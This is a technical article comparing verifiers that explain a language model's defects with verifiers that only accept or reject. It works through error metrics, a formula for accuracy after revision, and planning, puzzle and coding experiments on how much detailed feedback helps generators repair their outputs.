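# Verifier agents that explain defects, compared with accept-or-reject checks

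## What a checking agent returns and how it is scored

Developers often use a second model, or a second run of the same model, to catch a language model's mistakes. The *generator* is the model or agent that produces the output, and the *verifier* is the model, agent or program that checks it. Every check returns a *verdict*, which accepts or rejects the output. A rejection that gives no reason is a *bare rejection*. Some verifiers add a *critique*, a written account of what is wrong, and a model that writes critiques is a *critic*.

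A critique takes more work to produce than a verdict, and it adds a way to fail, because a verifier can correctly reject an output but give a false reason. In return, a generator that receives a critique should fix the defect on its next attempt more often than one that receives only a rejection. Sometimes it does, but in other cases a bare rejection and a fresh try work just as well. Telling these cases apart requires care about what verifiers return and how their errors are counted.

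### One fault, reported six ways

Suppose a generator has to write a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list of integers, and it produces this:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function works on most lists people would think to try, but it fails when every number is negative. A verifier that has found this fault can report it in several forms.

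| Form | What the verifier returns |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Reject |
| Score | 0.15, its estimate of the chance that the program is correct |
| Location | Line 2 |
| Diagnosis | `best` starts at 0, which exceeds every number in an all-negative list, so the loop never updates it |
| Counterexample | On `[-3, -1]` the program returns 0, and the right answer is -1 |
| Suggested fix | Replace `best = 0` with `best = xs[0]` |

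Anyone can run the counterexample and see the failure, but checking the diagnosis requires understanding the code. The counterexample doesn't explain the cause, though. A generator given only `[-3, -1]` might set `best` to -1000, which passes that input and fails on `[-5000]`. With a suggested fix, the generator doesn't have to work out its own, but it may copy the error if the fix is wrong.

A verdict can also be right when the critique is false. For example, a verifier might correctly reject `largest` but give the wrong reason, that the loop skips the last element. The loop is fine and the bug is in line 2, so a generator that follows the critique will break working code and leave the bug unfixed.

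### What happens after the check

How much of this a developer needs depends on the use. In *selection*, the generator writes several complete outputs and the verifier helps to pick one. Nobody will edit the rejected outputs, so the verifier doesn't need to explain what is wrong with them. A verdict is enough, though a score helps when several candidates pass. Learned verifiers go back to this use, in Cobbe and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the generator wrote many candidate solutions to each problem, and that a verifier trained to rank them raised performance on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems.

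In *revision*, the generator gets its own output back and tries again. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a code verifier called ARBITER, distinguishes picking a candidate, which requires a judgment about each one, from revising a candidate, which requires information about how it fails. A bare rejection still permits a revision, but it conveys only that the generator should try something else.

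In *training*, the check's result becomes a reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely, and it ordinarily takes a single number per output. A verdict or a score can serve as that number, but developers have to build a separate method to use a written diagnosis. Explanations are therefore most directly useful for revision.

### Counting the errors

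Take a verifier that checks 1,000 outputs, 600 of them correct and 400 wrong.

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Correct outputs | 60 | 540 | 600 |

*Recall* is the share of real defects that the verifier reports, here 280 of 400, or 0.70. *Precision* is the share of reported defects that are real, here 280 of 340, or 0.82. The 120 wrong outputs that the verifier accepts are *false acceptances*. The 60 correct outputs that it rejects, or 0.10 of all correct outputs, are *false alarms*.

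Now the generator revises everything in the rejected column. If it fixes 140 of the 280 wrong outputs there, the *repair rate* is 0.5. This rate excludes the 120 false acceptances, which are not sent back for revision, and the 60 false alarms, which had nothing to repair. *VeriFin* (2026), a system that checks numerical claims against company filings, defines recovery similarly but also requires the revised claim to pass the verifier. It compares a generic request to revise with a request that includes diagnostic detail. The generic condition gets one retry, while the diagnostic condition has two scores, one for the first attempt and one for up to three attempts. Only the first-attempt score is fairly comparable to the single generic retry.

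The share of right verdicts, 820 in 1,000, hides most of what matters. A verifier that accepted everything would still be right 600 times without catching a single fault. Precision has a different weakness, because it also depends on how often the generator is correct. If 900 of the 1,000 outputs were correct, the same verifier would catch 70 of the 100 wrong ones and raise 90 false alarms, and its precision would drop from 0.82 to 0.44.

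These counts treat each output as one unit, which suits verdicts but is too coarse for critiques. If a program has three faults and the verifier finds one, recall is perfect when counted by output but only one third when counted by defect. Similarly, the verifier that blamed the loop in `largest` made a correct rejection when counted by output but raised a false alarm when counted by defect. A high score for verdicts therefore doesn't show how many of the accompanying explanations are true.

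Researchers use the term "false positive" in opposite senses. For Deng and colleagues, it is a wrong program that the verifier accepts. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, study verifiers that grade an agent's work against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that the work must meet. They take "unmet" as the positive class, so their false positive is a criterion that the work meets but the verifier marks as failed. In the table above, Deng and colleagues would count 120 false positives and Dücker and colleagues would count 60. Precision and recall also depend on which class is positive, so high precision can mean reliable acceptances in one paper and reliable rejections in another.

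Which error does more harm depends on how the verdict is used. A false acceptance ends a revision loop with the fault still in place. When the verdict is used to select among programs, a false alarm can discard a correct one, as Deng and colleagues point out. When it is used as a training reward, Dücker and colleagues expect false acceptances to reinforce outputs that fail the rubric and false alarms to slow learning, though they measured neither effect.

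### Accuracy after one round

Five quantities determine how many outputs are correct after one round of checking and revision:

- *p*, the share of outputs that are correct at the start
- *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects (its detection rate, or recall by output)
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that it rejects
- *r*, the repair rate
- *b*, the chance that revising a correct output breaks it

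A correct output stays correct unless the verifier raises a false alarm and the revision then does damage, which has probability *f·b*. A wrong output becomes correct only if the verifier catches it and the generator repairs it, which has probability *d·r*. Adding the two groups gives the new accuracy:

*p′ = p(1 − f·b) + (1 − p)·d·r*

For the verifier in the table, *p* is 0.6, *d* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.1. If *b* is 0.3, the generator breaks 18 of the 60 correct outputs sent back to it. At a repair rate of 0.5 it fixes 140 wrong outputs and accuracy rises to 0.722, but at a rate of 0.2 it fixes only 56 and accuracy rises to 0.638. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the difference of 84 outputs in 1,000 comes entirely from how often the generator fixes the wrong outputs that were rejected.

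The same arrangement can lower the accuracy of a better generator. Let *p* be 0.9 and *f* be 0.2, with *d* still at 0.7, *r* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.3. The verifier sends back 180 of the 900 correct outputs, and the generator breaks 54 of them. It also sends back 70 of the 100 wrong outputs, and the generator fixes 35 of them. Accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.881, so the developer would do better to skip the check.

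The round helps only if *p* is below the break-even point, *d·r / (d·r + f·b)*. This threshold is 0.92 for the verifier in the table with a repair rate of 0.5. In the losing example it is 0.85, and the generator starts above it, at 0.9. Repeating the round does not remove this limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives an equivalent ratio for each question as the accuracy to which repeated self-correction converges, assuming the rates stay the same from round to round.

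The formula refines an older version with two rates. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) split accuracy after self-correction into the chance of keeping a right answer and the chance of fixing a wrong one. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms in its title. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 open-weight models that revised their own answers with no outside verifier. Zhang's recovery rate corresponds to *d·r* and the harm rate to *f·b*.

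Two of those models show how much the starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but because it had far more right answers than wrong ones, it fixed 122 and broke 159, a net loss of 1.1 percentage points. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on GSM8K. It also repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers, and although it spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, it had few right answers to lose and gained 25.5 points.

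Two rates are not enough to tell why a loop performs badly, though. If a loop fixes one wrong output in ten, the verifier may be missing nearly all the faults, or the generator may be unable to repair the ones the verifier finds. Both happen. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the problem was detection. When the verifier flagged an error, the loop supplied the correct reference fact, and the model repaired the error 80 to 97% of the time. But the verifier caught only 19% of formation-energy errors during generation, even with a detector added for them, and the errors that remained were the ones it had missed.

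*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the opposite failure. Two thirds of the studied model's failed solutions contained no false equation, so checking the written reasoning against itself could not find most failures. A test that compared the reasoning with the model's behaviour did find them, but accuracy still did not improve because a retry rarely repaired what the test had flagged. The paper recommends publishing repair and damage rates beside any detection score. This seems right, since *d* and *r* multiply and a small value of either offsets a large value of the other.

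Ten models that checked their own command-line work had results close to the invented numbers in the table. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that they detected 61% of their errors on average (*d* = 0.61), passed 90% of their correct work (*f* ≈ 0.10), and repaired about half of the errors they detected (*r* ≈ 0.5). Damage can be much larger than in the example. In a stress setting of *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), a correct plan became incorrect in 55% of instances, and a majority of eight judgments accepted 24% of these damaging rewrites. One of the damaged plans had correctly calculated a charge of $75, but only four of the eight judgments had approved it, too few to prevent a revision.

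### Where the explanation enters

In the formula, the verdict sets *d* and *f*, and the explanation acts mainly on *r* and *b*. A generator told that line 2 is at fault, and why, has a better chance of repairing `largest` than one that has to search the whole function. The explanation can raise or lower *b*. Given a specific complaint about a correct output, a generator may reject the complaint and leave the output alone, or accept it and change something that worked. Requiring an explanation can also affect *d* and *f*, because a verifier that has to write down a reason or find a failing input may reach different verdicts.

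An explanation has to produce better results than starting over, a baseline that is easy to underrate and requires only a bare rejection. If the generator discards every rejected output and tries again with the same chance *p* of success, then *r* equals *p* and *b* equals 1 − *p*. For the verifier in the table, this gives an accuracy of 0.744 after one round, slightly above the 0.722 from revisions that repair half of the faults.

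This calculation assumes that every attempt has an equal chance of success, but the problems a generator has just failed are on average harder for it than the rest. In the extreme case, where it always solves some problems and never solves the others, starting over repairs nothing. Explanations should therefore matter most on problems where fresh attempts keep failing. An experiment that compares retrying after a critique with not retrying at all will overstate what the critique contributed.

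### How much detail can help in principle

A guessing game shows how large the gain can be when the feedback is always true. The generator has to find a hidden string of ten bits. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, each rejection rules out one string, and the search can take 1,024 tries. If the verifier also reports the first wrong position, the generator can flip that bit, making the string correct up to and including that position. Any remaining error must come later in the string, so the generator gets at most ten rejections and succeeds by the eleventh try.

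Computer scientists proved gaps of this kind long before language models existed. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, analysed a learner that proposes a complete hypothesis to a teacher, who confirms or rejects it. In an ordinary "equivalence query", a rejection comes with a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the truth disagree. The learner has to succeed even if the teacher always picks the least helpful counterexample. In the restricted version, the teacher answers only yes or no.

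Angluin constructed a family of formulas that join groups of variables with "or", join the variables inside each group with "and", and never use "not". At one size, these formulas have 20 variables and 11 groups. With a checker that only rejects wrong proposals, any method needs at least 1,023 queries in the worst case to identify the formula, even if it can also ask whether particular inputs satisfy it. If the checker also returns counterexamples, Angluin's method needs at most 12 proposals and 220 questions about particular inputs.

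She also warns in her paper that a counterexample can add nothing to the verdict. If every proposal in the hidden-string game must be a single string, the teacher can return the rejected string as the counterexample. This is a legitimate answer, since that string belongs to the proposal and not to the truth, but the worst case stays at 1,023 queries, after which only one string is left. Detail helps when it rules out many alternatives at once, as a location does in this game, where it cuts the search from about a thousand tries to eleven.

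In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) compare several kinds of feedback using one measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest run of attempts in which each new attempt can still surprise a learner that has learned from the feedback on all the earlier ones. Their example is a solution of *L* steps, each drawn from a set of *S* possible steps. The table compares their result with the worst-case number of tries in two guessing games, which follows from direct counting.

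| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Growth of the difficulty measure | Ten bits | Ten letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that something is wrong | *S* to the power *L* | 1,024 | about 141 trillion |
| Position of the first wrong step | *S* × *L* | 11 | 251 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 11 | 11 |
| The complete right answer | constant | 2 | 2 |

A location is as good as a correction for bits, because a wrong bit has only one alternative. A correction is more useful for letters, since a generator given only the location may have to try 25 wrong letters at each named position. Most real errors resemble letters more than bits. Even so, the largest improvement by far comes from adding a location to a bare rejection.

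Xu and colleagues also prove that when feedback reveals at least as much as a reward, in a sense they define, the problem is no harder by their measure than it would be with the reward alone. The guarantees require that the learner's hypotheses include the true one, that the learner can tell whether a hypothesis fits the feedback, and that the true hypothesis fits the feedback on average at least as well as any other. The measure gives an upper limit on difficulty but not a lower one, because it is infinite for some trivially easy problems.

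Real verifiers fairly often give false critiques, which breaks the condition about truth, and a false location can make the guessing game impossible to win. If the verifier wrongly names position 4, and the generator flips that bit and treats it as settled, it will never reach the hidden string. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) addresses this danger in a setting where a user has several unstated requirements, such as wanting a film that is a comedy and from the 1990s. If a learner can detect only whether feedback contradicts the requirement it is testing, the number of tests it needs grows with the number of candidate requirements. If it can also extract the name of a missed requirement, the number of tests grows with the number of real requirements divided by the chance that an informative rejection yields such a name. With 500 candidates,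 three real requirements and a name half of the time, the first learner needs on the order of 500 tests and the second on the order of six, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Li and colleagues' algorithm, TRACE, treats each named requirement as a proposal. It generates outputs that satisfy the requirement and adopts it only if repeated feedback does not contradict it. On a film-recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time within 20 evaluated outputs and 86% within 60. Prompting methods with the same feedback and limits reached at most 42% and 48%, so much of an explanation's value depended on how the learner used it. The proof for the faster variant assumes that every extracted name is a real requirement. In experiments with false names, TRACE was less affected by them than a method that adopted each name directly, as long as TRACE's contradiction detector remained reliable.

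## Planning and reasoning puzzles: early tests of detailed feedback

In the guessing games, telling the generator where its error is saves it an enormous amount of searching. The first careful tests with language models found much smaller gains. In 2023 and 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University had GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, solve puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. The group varied how much feedback GPT-4 received after each failure and concluded that the amount hardly mattered. These experiments are the strongest evidence that most of the improvement comes from correct verdicts and enough tries, though the results on one puzzle suggest that detailed feedback does matter.

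### Blocksworld in 2023

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. Every action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is "clear", meaning nothing is on top of it.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 random Blocksworld problems. In one setup, GPT-4 also checked and critiqued its own plans. In the other, the verifier was VAL, a program that follows a plan action by action and reports any unmet precondition or goal. Each loop ended when the verifier accepted a plan or after 15 rounds.

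GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems in a single attempt, 55% with self-critique and 88% with VAL. Self-critique did worse than VAL mainly because GPT-4 approved bad plans. It accepted 38 of the 45 incorrect final plans and rejected only one of the 55 correct ones.

The group then varied VAL's messages. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems (74%) with bare rejections, 43 (86%) with messages identifying the first illegal action and its unmet preconditions, and 43 with a list of every error. The average number of rounds fell from 5.4 with bare rejections to 4.2 with the first error and 4.4 with all errors. Valmeekam and colleagues judged that detail had minimal influence, but 50 problems are too few to support that conclusion. The six-problem gap could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true gain of 20 percentage points.

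### One graph colouring at each level of feedback

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to four tasks. Graph colouring is the easiest to work through by hand. The generator has to give each vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. One of their graphs has 14 vertices, numbered 0 to 13, and these 17 edges:

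0–7, 0–8, 0–9, 0–11, 1–13, 2–9, 3–8, 3–11, 3–12, 4–12, 5–11, 6–9, 7–10, 7–13, 9–11, 10–13, 11–13

Three colours are enough for this graph. GPT-4 first gave colour 1 to vertices 0 to 4, colour 2 to vertices 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, and colour 3 to vertices 9, 10, 11 and 13. This colouring is wrong because three edges join vertices that both have colour 3. The next prompt depends on the level of feedback.

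| Level | What GPT-4 learns about its answer |
|---|---|
| Fresh retry | Nothing; it gets the original puzzle again |
| Bare rejection | The colouring is not correct |
| First error | 9 and 11 share an edge and both have colour 3 |
| All errors | The same for 9–11, 10–13 and 11–13 |
| Self-critique | 0 and 3 share an edge and both have colour 1; 9 and 11 share an edge and both have colour 3 |

Half of the self-critique is false, because no edge joins 0 and 3, and it misses two of the three real conflicts. Later critiques in the same run were no better. The fifteenth was of a colouring with two conflicts, 6–9 and 10–13. GPT-4 missed both and cited a nonexistent edge between 3 and 9.

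Even the true messages are of limited use here. A generator that is told that vertices 9 and 11 conflict will probably recolour one of them, but each has neighbours in both of the other colours, so changing either one alone creates a new conflict. The smallest complete repair changes vertices 5 and 10 to colour 1 and vertex 11 to colour 2. The checker reports where the conflict appears, but no message mentions vertex 5, so the generator still has to work out what else must change.

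### Feedback against plain retries

The other tasks were Blocksworld, the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic of Blocksworld but replaces its vocabulary with misleading words, such as "attack" and "feast" for actions. GPT-4 attempted 100 puzzles of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback and all of its earlier answers in the prompt. For the retries, Stechly and colleagues resent the original prompt until the exact checker accepted an answer.

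| Puzzles solved (%) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Exact checker, bare rejection | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Exact checker, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Up to 15 fresh tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Up to 25 fresh tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

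On three of the tasks, the levels of feedback differed by at most four points, which is well within chance for 100 puzzles. On those tasks, 25 fresh tries beat every kind of feedback. Fresh tries also take little compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. But the checker was essential. When the group took the most common of 15 answers without a checker, GPT-4 did about as well as in a single attempt.

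Detailed feedback made a large difference only in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh tries reached only 72%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2023 experiment found a difference in the same direction, with 74% against 86%. Stechly and colleagues describe the feedback levels as making very little difference, which fits the other three columns in the table but not the Blocksworld column.

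### When the model checks itself

Self-critique did worse than a single attempt on every task except Blocksworld. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Because it rejects so many correct answers, the self-critique loop discards them and runs out of rounds on a later, wrong one. On Blocksworld, where self-critique scored 15 points higher than a single attempt, GPT-4 rejected 24 of 155 correct plans and accepted 64 of 345 wrong ones.

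GPT-4's critiques were less accurate than its verdicts. Forty of its own Blocksworld plans contained an illegal action. It rejected 25 of them but never correctly identified the first illegal action and its unmet preconditions.

More accurate verdicts improved results on one task, Game of 24. When the group told GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging an answer, the share of correct verdicts rose from 87% to 99%, and the share of puzzles solved by the self-critique loop rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% solved with an exact checker. With the same instruction, the loop still solved 0% of the graph colouring problems.

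Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem more generally in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They defined "intrinsic self-correction" as revision that uses no outside information. On reasoning problems, models struggled to correct themselves this way, and their accuracy sometimes fell. These results concern critiques from an unreliable source, so they provide little evidence about what a correct critique would do.

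### Correct locations and better explanations

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, split self-correction into finding a mistake and fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of problem, such as sorting words and matching brackets, and labelled the first wrong step, if any, in each. Human annotators, who labelled four of the five sets, agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases.

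For the second half, the researchers supplied the true location of the mistake. PaLM 2 kept every step before it, generated a different version of the faulty step, and continued from there. As a control, it did the same from a randomly chosen location.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
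|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Restarting from the true location of the error fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting from a random location. PaLM 2 never read a critique in this experiment. The location only determined how much of the old solution to keep, so the gain shows the value of restarting in the right place. The figures for right answers that became wrong are rough, since most tasks had only 45 right answers to begin with.

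Successful correction also depends on locating mistakes accurately. In simulations with a locator that was sometimes wrong, corrections began to do more good than harm on most tasks at around 60 to 70% accuracy, which no model in the study reached overall. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate mistakes in school mathematics, even when given a reference solution.

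Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested explanations more directly. Their generators, Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote Python programs, which were checked against a full set of tests. For each failed program, the generator received an error message or an input that produced the wrong output. A model then explained the failure, and the generator used the explanation to try to fix the program. Because the test verdict was always correct and the generator already had evidence of the failure, the researchers could change the source of the explanation while keeping everything else the same.

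Olausson and colleagues found that when the same model wrote the code and explained its defects, repair was barely better than drawing an equal number of fresh programs. On APPS, a set of programming problems of varied difficulty, GPT-4 gained 5% relative to fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but lost 3% when it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each. Gains were larger on hard problems, up to 34% for GPT-3.5 on competition questions.

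When a stronger model wrote the explanations, repair beat both self-repair and fresh sampling at every budget. This held for Code Llama with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and for GPT-3.5 with explanations from GPT-4. In a small study with human programmers, replacing GPT-4's explanations with human ones raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%, which suggests that GPT-4 could use better explanations than it could write. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, also treats the quality of feedback as the main bottleneck in this line of work, and warns about critics that share the generator's blind spots.

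### Planning tests with newer models

Later results contradict the finding that models cannot usefully check their own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used self-critique to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. Their prompt tells the model to check each action's preconditions in order and write down the resulting state, much as VAL does. With a majority vote over five such checks, Gemini came close to its result with an exact checker. Gemma 2, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld. The gains are measured against a single attempt, so they include the effect of extra tries.

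Two papers show that feedback helps on planning tasks, but neither isolates what the detail adds. In *interwhen* (2026), a verifier's messages raised a reasoning model's probability of the right answer by 32.6 points on maze questions and 7.9 points on map questions. However, each question had four options, so just learning that one was wrong would also help. *GNNVerifier* (2026) gives the generator feedback on a whole plan, on its individual steps and on the links between them. Combining all three produced the steadiest improvement. When a cruder verifier judged the parts of a plan largely in isolation, the corrected plans were worse than the originals in several settings.

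*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the Arizona comparison with a current model, though on new puzzles. The generator sees a railway board and adds track. A simulator then moves all the cars at once and reports whether each arrives safely and in order. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, had five attempts at each of 180 puzzles, and the researchers ran every condition three times. All conditions began from the same first answers, 22.8% of which were correct.

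| What Terra receives after a failure | Solved within five answers |
|---|---|
| Fresh retry | 36.5% |
| Bare rejection | 36.1% |
| Type of error and its cells on the board | 35.4% |
| The same, plus three states of the board as text | 37.8% |
| The same, plus three pictures of the failed run | 39.6% |

Feedback on the location of the error worked no better than reporting only that the layout had failed. Picture feedback scored 3.5 points higher than bare rejection (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6.1) but used more tokens. With 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh retries solved 40.6% of puzzles and picture feedback solved 39.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

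In the first revisions, Terra removed the reported fault in 175 of 417 failed layouts after seeing pictures, compared with 70 in fresh retries. The overall gain was small because 132 of those 175 revisions failed somewhere else. In all, 56 attempts solved the puzzle after pictures, 39 after a bare rejection and 33 in fresh retries. As in the graph colouring, a local fix often moved the conflict to another part of the board. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on Terra only. On a harder set of puzzles, the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 42% of its failures and Terra repaired 5%. These tests always used pictures, so how much worse Sol would do with bare rejections is unknown.

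### Why the results differ

False critiques explain much of the trouble with self-critique. Varying the level of feedback from an exact checker made very little difference on most puzzles, and false critiques cannot explain this because all the checker's messages were true.

GPT-4 may have been too weak to use the detail. Results on Mystery Blocksworld, whose logic and error messages differ from Blocksworld's only in vocabulary, support this idea. Naming the first error added 27 points on Blocksworld but nothing on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 could hardly plan at all. Weakness is not the whole explanation, though, because Code Llama and GPT-3.5 were weaker than GPT-4 and still benefited from better explanations. Terra gained little from detailed feedback, even though it could predict how a layout would run in 91% of cases when given the layout as text.

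The success of simple retries explains another part. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 28% of the puzzles within 15 tries, 42% within 25 and 70% within 150. An explanation adds little while new tries keep finding solutions and an exact checker identifies them. Learning that an expression equals 12 also doesn't reveal which expression equals 24. In Blocksworld, the success rate was 68% after 15 tries and rose only four points with ten more, so an explanation had room to help.

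Retries also stalled in graph colouring, but detailed feedback did not help there. The most likely reason is that a colouring, unlike a plan, has no order. When VAL reports the first illegal action in a plan, every action before it is legal, and the unmet precondition suggests the missing step. For example, if the red block isn't clear, something has to come off it. The error locations in Tyen and colleagues' experiment also left a correct beginning to build on. A colouring or a railway layout has no such beginning, and the reported fault may be a side effect of a choice made elsewhere.

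This account is based on a few puzzles, but it also fits the code experiments, in which a failing test shows how the code fails and a good explanation adds why. It doesn't establish which part of a critique helps. VAL's first-error message contains both a location and a reason, so the Blocksworld gain cannot show which of them GPT-4 needed.

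## Experiments that change only the feedback

To isolate what an explanation contributes, researchers have to hold the task, the generator and the number of tries fixed and change only the message that follows a failure. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 do this on tasks beyond planning puzzles. On some tasks a detailed message doubles the share of faults that the generator repairs, and on others the generator does better by starting again. The largest gains come when the message contains something the generator could not have worked out alone. Those gains are also the hardest to interpret, because the message may contain part of the answer.

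### Retries and revisions on one scale

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares fresh retries with revisions across 16 models and seven benchmarks. For retries, it uses Pass@K, the standard measure of how often a model solves a problem at least once in *K* independent tries. For revisions, it introduces Seq@K, in which the model gets the same number of tries but receives feedback after each failure.

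*Pass@K = mean over problems of E[max over t ≤ K of V(Yₜ)], with Yₜ drawn from π(· | x)*

*Seq@K = mean over problems of E[max over t ≤ K of V(Yₜ)], with Yₜ drawn from π(· | x, Hₜ₋₁)*

Here *x* is the problem, *Yₜ* is attempt number *t*, and *π* is the model's distribution of answers given its prompt. *V* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, so the maximum is 1 if any attempt succeeds, and *E* averages over the model's random choices. The formulas differ only in *Hₜ₋₁*, the history, which contains every earlier attempt and the feedback on it.

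If a model solves a problem with probability 0.2 on each fresh try, its Pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. If feedback raises the chance to 0.4 on every later attempt, Seq@5 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6⁴, or 0.90. But if seeing its failed attempt makes the model repeat itself, and the chance falls to 0.1, Seq@5 is only 0.48. A revision loop can therefore do worse than plain retries even when all the feedback is true.

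Yen and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback:

- *Binary feedback* is a bare rejection.
- *Raw verifier feedback* passes on the verifier's own output. In coding, the generator sees at most two of the tests that it failed, along with the input, the right result and its own program's result for each. On one rubric-graded benchmark it is the verdict on each criterion.
- *Critic feedback* is a critique from a language model, which can be the generator itself. Some critics see the grading rubric and others don't.

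Even with binary feedback, the generator knows that it failed and can see what it tried, unlike in a fresh retry.

### Critiques with and without the rubric

CLBench DKR is a benchmark of domain-knowledge reasoning in which an assistant must apply specialist rules. In one task, it reviews a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. An answer succeeds only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, so Yen and colleagues also measured partial progress. They counted how many of the first attempt's failed criteria passed in the best later attempt, the one that met the most criteria. The table pools results from five models, each tested on 30 tasks.

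| What the generator receives | Failed criteria repaired | Passed criteria broken |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt only | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| Earlier answers and a bare rejection | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| Earlier answers and critiques written without the rubric | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| Earlier answers and critiques written with the rubric | 73.8% | 2.1% |

On average, neither bare rejections nor critiques written without the rubric did noticeably better than independent retries. The effect of critiques without the rubric varied by model. They raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 30.8% to 42.0% and lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 37.2% to 26.0%. With the rubric, every model's repair rate was between 69.8% and 77.1%.

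The two kinds of critic differed in style as well as in whether they had the rubric. Every critic without the rubric wrote in a "Socratic" style, asking pointed questions, while the rubric-aware critics for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 gave direct instructions. But the other three models received questions in both conditions, and their repair rates still rose from 31–44% without the rubric to 70–75% with it, so style can't account for most of the gap.

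A model can also repair most of its failed criteria without fully solving the task. With rubric-aware critiques, Opus 4.7 repaired 77.1% of its failed criteria but fully solved only half of the tasks in five attempts. In five independent attempts, it solved 7%.

### Bare rejections in code

In coding, a rejection without an explanation can help a strong generator a lot. Yen and colleagues used MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, where each task requires a simple Python function and a harder one that builds on it. Each figure below is the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts, averaged over three runs.

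| Generator | MBPP Pro: retries | Bare rejection | Failed tests | HumanEval Pro: retries | Bare rejection | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

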